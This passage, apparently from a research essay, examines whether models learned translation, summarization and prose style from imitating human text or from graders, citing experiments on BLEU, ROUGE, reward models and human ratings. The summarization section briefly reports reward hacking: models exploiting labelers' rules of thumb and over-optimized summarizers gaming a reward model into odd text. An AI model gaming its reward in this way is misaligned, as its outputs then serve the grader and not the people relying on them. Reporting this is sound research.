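| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 |

Crowd-workers compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese. They preferred the BLEURT-trained systems for coverage, meaning that less of the original content was missing, in 23 per cent of comparisons, and the original systems in 17 per cent. The rest were ties. The BLEURT-trained systems led on coverage in all three languages, though only by 22 per cent to 20 in Japanese, where the BLEU scores alone would suggest that training had badly damaged the system. Results for accuracy of meaning varied between languages. Fluency did not improve, and the researchers suggest this is because imitation had already made the systems fluent.

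This is evidence, though weak, that a grader based on human judgement can add something. With 50 comparisons per language, the overall difference in coverage is about nine sentences out of 150, which could easily be chance. Most of the workers were not expected to understand the original and judged the translations against the reference. The systems that Shu and colleagues trained with a version of BLEU as the reward also beat the original systems, including on accuracy of meaning, where workers preferred them by 26 per cent to 16. That result fits poorly with the paper's argument that the choice of metric makes the difference.

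The researchers also read 40 translations for which BLEURT rose sharply while BLEU fell, and judged 25 of them better, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one, the system replaced "modern scientific breakthroughs" with "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which was closer to the reference's "recent". But they found that the BLEURT score could change considerably when only a rare surname changed. A learned metric can account for meaning, which BLEU does not, but its errors are harder to predict.

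Even if the improvement is entirely real, the learned metric refined a translator that imitation had already made usable. The metric was also trained on human ratings.

### Translations that nobody collected

Later language models learned to translate largely without such organized collections of pairs. Like GPT-2, they relied on translations that happen to appear in ordinary text.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) investigated how much such accidental bilingual text contributed to the abilities of PaLM, a much larger language model from Google. The researchers found translated sentence pairs in PaLM's training text for many languages, with more pairs for languages that had more text overall. They also trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation noticeably worse, but the effect weakened as the models grew.

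The weaker effect in larger models suggests that they can also learn more from text in each language separately. One possible reason is that people everywhere write about the same events and objects. Neither way of learning involves grading the model's translations.

### Common and rare languages

Comparing translation quality across languages can test the verifiability thesis, which holds that ease of checking determines how well a model learns a skill. Someone who knows the source and target languages can check a translation into Tlingit about as quickly as one into French, so if the thesis were right, quality should be similar across languages. If models learn by imitation, quality should be higher in languages with more text.

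Reports from people who work with these models suggest that translation quality depends on the amount of training text. Fortune (2025) reported that models were strongest in English and other major languages and had trouble translating smaller ones that tens of millions of people speak. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organization, told the magazine that a model will make up translations for words it has not learned. She warned that machine-made collections of text could then contain words that no native speaker uses. Later models trained to imitate that text would copy the invented words. The University of Edinburgh also attributes the limits of language models to data, and notes that training text underrepresents most languages.

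The pattern is hard to measure, partly because BLEU scores from different languages and test sets are not comparable. Shu and colleagues' Romanian system learned from 608,000 sentence pairs and scored 34 BLEU, while their German system learned from 4.5 million and scored 30, but this does not mean that less text is better. Wu and colleagues considered German harder than French because it had fewer sentence pairs and because German words take more forms, but their scores cannot separate the two causes.

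GPT-2 scored much better when translating into English than into French. This comparison is slightly cleaner, because anyone who can check a translation in one direction can also check one in the other.

French also has more bilingual readers than Tlingit, more existing translations to compare with, and more companies willing to pay for improvements. Learned metrics depend on human ratings, which are easier to collect for common languages too. So comparing common and rare languages does not hold checking perfectly constant. Google's experiment partly addresses this problem because it kept the text the same and introduced only a new grader. The human ratings did not change.

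Accounts of the Stanford talk in which Wei used the Tlingit example suggest that he would accept much of this explanation. According to Founder Collective, he listed five signs that AI will improve quickly at a task, including abundant data and a single objective metric. Translation between the 50 most common languages had all five, while Tlingit lacked the data. An unsigned summary, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, also treats abundant data as a separate factor, except for tasks with one clear metric, where reinforcement learning can produce its own data.

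Founder Collective's essay also counts scarce data as a failure of verification, on the grounds that there are too few examples "to verify against". A published Tlingit translation could be used to check a model's output, but imitation training mainly uses it as an example to copy. Counting every shortage of demonstrations as a shortage of verification makes the thesis much harder to test, because the success of imitation will always seem to confirm it.

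### Did BLEU help by guiding researchers?

A defender of the thesis can reply that researchers were grading systems with BLEU all along, even when it wasn't a reward, because they used BLEU scores to choose between systems. Wu and colleagues used it to compare ways of splitting words into tokens, and to set two numbers that control how the network searches for its final translation. They tried 36 combinations of these two numbers, and the best raised BLEU on their development sentences from 30.3 to 31.4, a bigger gain than reinforcement learning produced.

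This objection is partly right. Without an automatic measure, people would have had to judge every experiment, and progress would probably have been slower. BLEU was good enough for comparing experiments because the differences between old and new kinds of system were large, and human raters confirmed the largest ones.

But choosing the best of 36 settings conveys at most 5.2 bits of information, none of it about French vocabulary. Researchers used BLEU to choose a network that learned well, but the network learned its vocabulary and grammar from 36 million pairs of sentences produced by human translators. When BLEU and human ratings gave different results for reinforcement learning, Google followed the human ratings.

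### How researchers judge translation now

The main public test of machine translation is the annual evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The titles of its reports, cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), suggest how the field's view has changed. In 2023, large language models were "here but not quite there yet". The 2024 title was "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet". The 2025 title was "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets", so the organizers evidently thought the older tests had become too easy to be informative. The 2026 report, which *Pearmut* (2026) lists as forthcoming, has "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in its title, so people still judge the translations.

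WMT has also become stricter about who evaluates translations. It used to rely partly on crowd-workers who compared a translation with a reference without consulting the original, but it now employs professional translators who work from the original text. The experiments in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirm an earlier finding that helps to justify the change. Crowd-workers tended to make a milder version of BLEU's mistake, ranking human translations lower when they departed from the reference and favouring literal machine translations.

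Automatic metrics have improved since 2016, but the organizers still use human judgments for the official ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked that year's entries by automatic metrics but said the official human ranking would replace theirs because it was more reliable. They were particularly concerned about systems that produce several translations and use an automatic metric to pick one, because such a system can rank too high if the ranking uses a similar metric.

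## Did summarization come from imitation or from human ratings?

Models got most of their ability to summarize from pretraining, and human-written instructions, demonstrations and ratings then trained them to use it reliably on request. The first general language model whose summaries readers clearly preferred to those of specialized summarizers had learned partly from outputs that people had scored, so summarization is a weaker counterexample to the verifiability thesis than translation is.

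GPT-2's summaries, prompted only with "TL;DR:", show what imitation alone could do in 2019. They scored barely higher than random sentences from the article, even though Radford and colleagues sampled each token from the two most probable ones to reduce repetition and copying. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the model's ability to summarize "rudimentary".

### What ROUGE measures

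ROUGE, the overlap score behind those results, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Researchers divide the count separately by the length of the summary and the length of the reference, and usually report the harmonic mean of the two fractions, multiplied by 100.

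Suppose the reference summary of an article is "Engineers found cracks in the bridge, which will stay closed until May". Another writer might summarize the article as "The closure of the bridge until May will cost local shops thousands". The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both is "the bridge until May", four words out of twelve, so ROUGE-L is 33. Replacing "closed" with "open" in the reference makes it false, but eleven of the twelve words still match, so the score is 92.

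BLEU has the same trouble with wording. Summaries have an additional problem, because two good writers may leave out different facts.

### Training on human comparisons

OpenAI first tried to improve GPT-2's summaries with human judgements later in 2019. It hired people, called labelers, to choose between four summaries at a time, and collected 60,000 of these choices. Labelers liked the resulting models' summaries, but they liked a copy of the article's first three sentences even better. OpenAI suspected that the labelers were relying on simple rules of thumb and that the models had learned to exploit them.

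Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with larger models and much closer contact with the labelers. They wanted to move beyond imitation because its loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. They used Reddit posts whose authors had added their own "TL;DR" summary. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships. Training had four steps:

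1. The researchers took pretrained models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and trained them to imitate the authors' summaries.
2. Labelers read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The researchers collected about 65,000 such comparisons.
3. A copy of the imitation-trained model became the reward model. It learned to give each summary a score, r, that predicted the labelers' choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the summarizer towards summaries with higher scores.

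The loss in step 3, for one comparison, is

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model scores one summary 1 point higher than another, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring one. Only differences between scores matter, so labelers don't have to define what makes a summary good.

The reward in step 4 also includes a penalty:

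reward = r(summary) − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability the imitation-trained model gives the summary, p_new is the probability after reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary therefore gets a lower reward if the imitation-trained model would hardly ever have written it.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own in 61 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the authors. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, partly because they were longer. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers would prefer them about 65 per cent of the time.

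Labelers also scored summaries out of 7. The larger model trained on human ratings got full marks for 45 per cent of its summaries, compared with 23 per cent for the human-written summaries and 20 per cent for a model of the same size trained only to imitate them. Imitation brought the model close to the level of the people it copied, and training on ratings then made it better than them.

The grader fell well short of Wei's standard of low noise. In one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent. In 97 per cent of cases, the larger reward model could tell an accurate summary from one that swapped people's roles. But it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58 per cent of the time.

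Some of the improvement in the experiment may have come from better human input rather than from the use of ratings. Reddit users often write their summaries quickly, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of careful work. In a fair test, people would have spent the same effort writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive.

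They also tested the models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, without further training for most of the models. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that imitated Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained model, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model that imitated Reddit summaries, then learned from ratings | 175 | 5.25 |
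| Model that imitated the news sites' summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the model trained on ratings scored 0.65 points higher than the model that was only pretrained, and part of that gap again reflects length. Copying an article's first three sentences scored higher than every model in the table, because journalists tend to put the main points first.

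### Optimizing the reward model too hard

The penalty in step 4 is necessary because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgement. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with penalties of different strengths. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores corresponded to worse summaries.

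The average of the logarithm in the penalty measures how far a model has moved from the imitation-trained one. It was 18 nats for the smaller of the final models and 14 for the larger. It reached 250 in one over-optimized model, which wrote in a strange dialect. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary started "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and several of its other summaries ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

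Optimizing ROUGE worked even worse. The researchers had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE to choose, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

### Readers and metrics disagree about GPT-3

By 2022, OpenAI offered versions of GPT-3 that could follow written requests. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared one of them, text-davinci-002, with two systems that learned from large collections of news summaries. BRIO's developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one collection at a time, and it had the best published scores. T0's developers trained it on many language tasks, including news summarization.

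GPT-3 might have processed the standard test articles during pretraining, so Goyal and colleagues used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022. They asked GPT-3 for a three-sentence summary of each CNN article and a one-sentence summary of each BBC article. They also helped BRIO by replacing its obviously defective summaries, about 30 per cent of those for the BBC articles, with other attempts.

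Sixty people judged the CNN summaries and another sixty judged the BBC summaries, with three people for each article. The researchers asked them to pick the best and worst summaries based on what they would like to find when browsing the web, and did not define quality for them. The table gives the percentage of articles for which a majority chose each system. Ties were possible.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
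|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |

Readers preferred GPT-3's summaries by a wide margin overall, but people evidently want different things from a summary. All three judges chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30 per cent of the articles, and at least one judge picked BRIO's as the best for more than 60 per cent of the CNN articles.

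ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points below the fine-tuned systems on average. It trailed BRIO by 6.7 points on CNN articles and 20.4 on the BBC collection. Earlier research had treated a difference of 5 points or more as a reliable sign that people would prefer the higher-scoring system. The ROUGE scores came from older test articles, not the ones the readers judged, but the researchers noticed no difference in GPT-3's quality between the two sets.

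A rough comparison with GPT-2 makes ROUGE's failure even clearer. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 across ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on CNN and Daily Mail articles, while text-davinci-002 averaged 22.6 on CNN and 27.0 on Daily Mail. The scores differ little, even though GPT-2's summaries were rudimentary and readers preferred text-davinci-002's to those of the best specialized system.

### Why the metrics failed

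ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles a particular set of references, and fine-tuned systems learn to produce that resemblance. T0, for example, scored higher than GPT-3 on the three collections included in its training, and lower on the fourth, which was not included.

The references were also bad. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, they were the bullet points that accompany each article. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each reference was the article's first sentence, which was removed and treated as a summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a system trained on such pairs learns to make things up. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), people checked whether the XSum references were faithful, meaning that the article supported what they stated.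 The average faithfulness score was only 37 per cent.

With references like these, systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers for better references, the relationship became positive. A defender of the verifiability thesis could therefore say that summarization had a usable automatic grader whenever somebody paid for good references. But ROUGE becomes less accurate as summaries improve. In the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, it matched labelers' preferences in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50 per cent for the model trained on ratings, which is no better than chance. Their larger reward model matched labelers' preferences in 62 per cent of those harder comparisons.

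Goyal and colleagues also tried seven reference-free metrics, which compare a summary only with the article. Some generate questions and check whether the answers found in the summary match those in the article. Others use a trained classifier to estimate whether the article implies the summary. None matched the readers' ranking on both kinds of article. Most scored GPT-3's summaries low for factual accuracy, although the researchers rarely found errors in them.

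They offer two reasons. The developers of some of these metrics had used reference summaries as examples of accurate ones, so resemblance to the references still affected the score. Others had designed and tested their metrics using the mistakes of older, fine-tuned systems, which GPT-3 did not necessarily make. Scores also tended to be lower for summaries that paraphrased the article instead of copying its wording.

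### What instruction tuning added

The readers' ratings show that a model can become good at summarizing without a good automatic metric, but they don't establish that imitating ordinary text is enough. OpenAI had instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, meaning it had trained the model further on tasks phrased as requests.

Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and concluded that instruction tuning mattered more than size. An instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters wrote more coherent and relevant summaries than the original GPT-3, which had 500 times as many. These are some of their results for CNN and Daily Mail articles:

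| Source of the summary | Examples in prompt | Faithfulness | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | None | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Five | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, about 350 million parameters | None | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| text-davinci-002, about 175 billion parameters | None | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
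| The news sites' own summaries | – | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |

The second row considerably weakens the conclusion. Putting five examples in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, yet it closed the whole gap in faithfulness between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, 87 per cent of the gap in coherence and 76 per cent of the gap in relevance. The original model must therefore have been able to summarize much better than it did when prompted without examples.

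When the original GPT-3 fails, it often seems to have strayed from the task. After summarizing an article about a £140,000 handbag, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?", as a web page with reading exercises might well do. Examples in the prompt make such continuations less likely, and instruction tuning does so permanently. Instruction tuning may also have improved the summaries themselves, since text-davinci-002 remained slightly ahead on coherence and relevance.

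Language models can also pick up the faults of the examples in a prompt along with their form. Adding five of the poor XSum references to the prompt raised the coherence of the original GPT-3's summaries from 2.78 to 4.69 but lowered their faithfulness from 80 to 69 per cent. For text-davinci-002, faithfulness fell from 97 to 77 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used summaries by freelance writers as a harder standard. They asked people to compare a writer's summary with one of the same article by text-davinci-002, and on average people liked the two equally. Individuals hardly agreed with each other about which was better, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The styles were very different. The passages the model copied from the article averaged 12 words, compared with two for the writers.

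One judge had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words, but preferred the model's more literal summaries 57 per cent of the time. If people value something different from what they write, a model can learn something from ratings that it cannot learn from demonstrations. One writer is weak evidence of such a difference, and Zhang and colleagues call for more analysis.

### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

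Goyal and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained the model. They believed that its predecessor had been trained on requests for summaries, but not on the standard news collections. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the model might have succeeded because it learned from human preferences, as in Stiennon and colleagues' work.

According to OpenAI's published index of its models, however, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and outputs from its own models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Scale, a company that provides labelers, describes the training the same way in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* and says that only the next version, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning with a reward model.

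Human graders rated outputs, and those ratings determined which ones became training examples for text-davinci-002. The model then learned from those examples token by token, as it would from any other text, and received no signal from the outputs the graders rejected.

We can separate the contributions of imitation and ratings only roughly. The results with five examples suggest that pretraining supplied most of the skill, including the ability to stay faithful to an article. Instruction tuning made the model summarize when someone simply asked. It is unclear from OpenAI's description how much the highly rated outputs added to the human-written demonstrations. The best evidence on the value of ratings is still the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which using ratings clearly improved on imitating mediocre summaries.

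### Summaries since 2025

More recent base models seem to depend less on instruction tuning to summarize well. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models. Except for the Llama 3.2 family, they summarized about equally well before and after instruction tuning, and the untuned versions were often more consistent with the facts in the article. Tuning mainly corrected the Llama 3.2 models' tendency to include too much detail. The best small models, including one with about 3 billion parameters, matched models with 70 billion.

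The researchers note that this result contradicts Zhang and colleagues, and leave the explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that newer pretraining text contains many more requests with good answers, some written by instruction-tuned models. If so, testing a base model would no longer isolate what models learn from ordinary human text. But the result fits the earlier evidence that tuning mostly brings out an ability the base model already has, and it suggests that tuning can make summaries somewhat less faithful.

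Faithfulness is now a more useful test than fluency. Zhang and colleagues had already stopped rating fluency in 2023 because nearly all the summaries were fluent. The evaluations described here used news articles or Reddit posts, which are short and easy to check. Summaries of scientific papers can fail more subtly, by overgeneralizing. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in 40 older men over six weeks, and the summary says the drug reduces pain. Nothing in the summary is invented, and a labeler who values brevity might prefer it, but the study doesn't support a claim about women, younger people or longer treatment.

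Imitation does little to prevent this mistake. A missing qualification, like a single wrong number in a long answer, adds little to the loss, and people who write about science often leave qualifications out themselves. To notice the omission, someone has to read the paper and understand what its sample can show, which takes far longer than judging whether the summary reads well.

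## How did models learn fluent prose and the imitation of style?

Models learned to write fluently by predicting text that people had written, and they had been learning this way for years by the time Zhang and colleagues stopped rating the fluency of summaries. Larger networks trained on more text wrote better, and by 2020 ordinary readers could hardly tell a short news article by GPT-3 from one by a journalist. Models took longer to imitate a particular author convincingly. Expert readers preferred imitations written by people until researchers trained a model further on each author's books.

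### From single characters to news articles

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) described small networks that learned to predict the next character of a text. A recurrent network processes a text one step at a time and keeps a running record of what came before. These networks started without any words, so they had to learn even spelling from the order of the letters. Karpathy printed samples from one network as it trained on *War and Peace*. The first were jumbled letters with spaces at word-like intervals. Short, common words appeared next, followed by longer words and names.

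Another network learned from Shakespeare's complete works and wrote speeches with characters' names above them. *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025) reproduces a speech by King Lear that begins "O, if you were a feeble sight, the courtesy of your law". The speech briefly sounds like Shakespeare but has no meaning.

GPT-2 could keep to a subject for several paragraphs, and GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. To find out how well GPT-3 wrote, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. They gave the model three real articles as examples, followed by the title and subtitle of another, and it wrote an article of about 200 words. For each size of model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz that mixed real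 articles with the model's.

People identified the source correctly 86 per cent of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Their accuracy was 76 per cent for the smallest ordinary model, with 125 million parameters, 55 per cent for a model with 13 billion, and 52 per cent for the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Articles of about 500 words were no easier to detect. These were all base models, so the improvement came from larger networks that imitated human text more closely.

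Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found much the same with other kinds of text. They paid 780 people to read five stories, news articles or recipes each and judge whether a person or a machine wrote them. People were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9 per cent when they came from GPT-3. The drop was largest for stories, from 62 to 48 per cent.

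### Why detection is not a judgement of quality

Brown and colleagues considered people's inability to detect a model's writing "a potentially important measure of quality". A detection test measures how closely a model imitates human text, at least in ways that readers notice, but a lot of human writing is bad. Clark and colleagues took their human stories from Reddit without selecting for quality, so a model could have matched them perfectly and still written weak stories. A model that wrote far better than Reddit users might even have been easier to detect.

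Many readers also looked for the wrong signs. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 explanations and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. In the GPT-3 tests, people guessed "human" about two thirds of the time, although half of the texts came from the model. Practice with a few explained examples made people pay more attention to content but raised their accuracy only to 55 per cent. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, reports that people also tend to think a text is human if it is grammatical and uses common word pairs, although both are more typical of machine text.

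An article can pass as human writing even when its facts are wrong. The GPT-3 article that people found hardest to detect was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and they identified its source correctly only 12 per cent of the time. According to the article, the church had split once before, in 1968, when some members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodists that year.

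People still have trouble detecting machine-written news. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (*Can Humans Tell?*, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on articles from six models. Participants could not reliably tell any model's articles from human ones, even when the model had 7 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size. Participants who reported knowing more about the field tended to do better.

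### Poems in the style of famous poets

Poetry is a harder test, because a poet's style is more distinctive than a news agency's. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it wrote for each. Then 1,634 people, most of whom rarely read poetry, each read five real poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and judged whether a human or a machine had written each poem. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and were more likely to call ChatGPT's poems human than the real ones.

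In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on scales from 1 to 7. They rated ChatGPT's poems about one point higher for overall quality than the human poets' poems. Telling people that a poem was by AI lowered its rating by about 0.8 points compared with telling them that it was by a human poet, whoever had written it. Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. They also think that readers who expected AI poems to be bad took their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a human had written it.

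Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read the same poems but found that a simple rule could separate them. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. It is right for about 88 per cent of ChatGPT's poems and 88 per cent of those by human poets. Readers could therefore tell the poems apart easily, but only if they knew what to look for.

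Davis also considered the poems poor imitations. ChatGPT caught something of each poet's mood, but he found no resemblance in style except in the sonnets it wrote in imitation of Shakespeare. Walt Whitman is famous for long, unrhymed lines, but ChatGPT's imitations of him used neat, rhyming stanzas. The general readers in the experiments had liked the poems even though, in Davis's view, ChatGPT had failed at its task of imitating the poets.

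Whitman's poems are all over the web, and ChatGPT's pretraining text almost certainly included many of them, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the failure. A short prompt may have been too weak to make the model write like Whitman rather than write a typical poem. If so, further training on one writer's work should help the model imitate that writer.

### Training on an author's complete works

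Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this on prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They paid 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, a writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions.

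For 30 of the authors, all living, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. The procedure had three steps:

1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happened in each passage.
3. The copy of GPT-4o learned to produce the original passage when given the description and the author's name.

The third step is imitation training, and no step in the procedure scores the model's own writing for style or quality. The researchers left the passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate out of the training data, and checked that the model's excerpts did not copy phrases from the books.

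The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, but none judged their own work. They and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. When they judged style, they could also consult the author's original passage. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt.

| Question | Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
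|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Expert | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | 51% | 80% |
| Which is better written? | Expert | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper. These ratios can make the effects look larger than they are. For example, the ratio for expert readers' judgements of the fine-tuned models' style is 8.16, which corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt 74 per cent of the time.

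Fine-tuning reversed expert readers' preference on both questions. General readers had already considered the prompted models' excerpts slightly better written than the human ones. Fine-tuning strengthened that preference and led them to prefer the models' excerpts on style too.

The two conditions differed in more than training, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. Comparing results author by author removes part of this problem. Fine-tuning increased the preference for AI text on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 24.

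The verifiability thesis cannot easily attribute this improvement to a better grader, because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not add one. OpenAI had already used human ratings to shape GPT-4o in post-training, but the prompted version had benefited from the same ratings, and expert readers still preferred human writing to that of the prompted models. The demonstrations changed, from 20 passages in a prompt to thousands of training targets.

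However, the preference for AI writing was no stronger when the imitated author had written more. A few books may be enough to teach a style to a model that can already write.

Fine-tuning may also have worked partly by removing clichés and other traits typical of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among the prompted excerpts, expert readers tended to dislike those that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, and the number of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable influence.

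These results do not show that the models wrote as well as Rushdie or Atwood, because the human excerpts they were compared with were also imitations, by writers near the start of their careers. And 450 words is too short to test plot or character. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested could not sustain a long narrative on their own.

### Is there a reliable grader of writing now?

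An automatic grader of writing can only be as reliable as the human preferences it tries to predict. The expert readers agreed about writing quality more than the general readers did. Agreement among experts was 0.41 on the prompted excerpts and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among general readers it was 0.08 and 0.12. Two experts would therefore choose the same excerpt roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and two general readers roughly 55 to 65 per cent.

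Two collections of paired texts from 2025 allow a comparison with automatic graders. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that people wrote for the same prompt on Reddit and counts the one with more votes as better. It includes only pairs in which the winning story was posted later, so the winner's extra votes didn't come from being available for longer. It also ensures that longer stories don't win more often than shorter ones.

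In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying and colleagues (2025) used 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, including poems, scripts and advertisements. They removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical errors to test whether graders could recognize creativity, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

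| Collection | Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Small open-source models as judges | 56–60% |
| LitBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training | 73% |
| LitBench | Best reward models trained on Reddit votes | 78% |
| Beyond Correctness | Four standard reward models, average | 52.7% |
| Beyond Correctness | Fourteen language models as judges, average | 53.9% |
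| Beyond Correctness | Three reward models that reason before choosing, average | about 65% |

The trained reward models did well on LitBench because they had learned from 43,827 other pairs from the same Reddit community. They learned the community's taste, including its fondness for surprising endings and jokes. This taste carried over to new material to some extent. When Fein and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best and worst of many stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, crowd-workers generally agreed with its choices.

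General-purpose reward models had no such preparation and scored close to chance on the other collection. Such models can reach 95 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test in which the worse answer often contains an error or is unsafe. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors. If that is right, these models are much less useful for improving prose that is already correct.

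The paper's figures warrant some caution. According to its summary, reward models that reason before choosing reach 81.8 per cent, but only one of the three did so, and only in English. The other two scored 57 and 63 per cent in English. Two standard reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The pairs were supposed to be matched for length, but the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

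The two papers also report conflicting results on whether reasoning helps a grader. In LitBench, training a reward model to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent, but the best grader in *Beyond Correctness* also reasoned before choosing. The graders learned from different data and judged different kinds of text, so neither result settles the question.

Results from marketing are also discouraging. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how model judges and panels of people ranked language models for creativity. The correlation between the rankings was typically 0.35 or less, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Replacing one model judge with another often changed the order, and the paper advises against using model judges in place of expert review.

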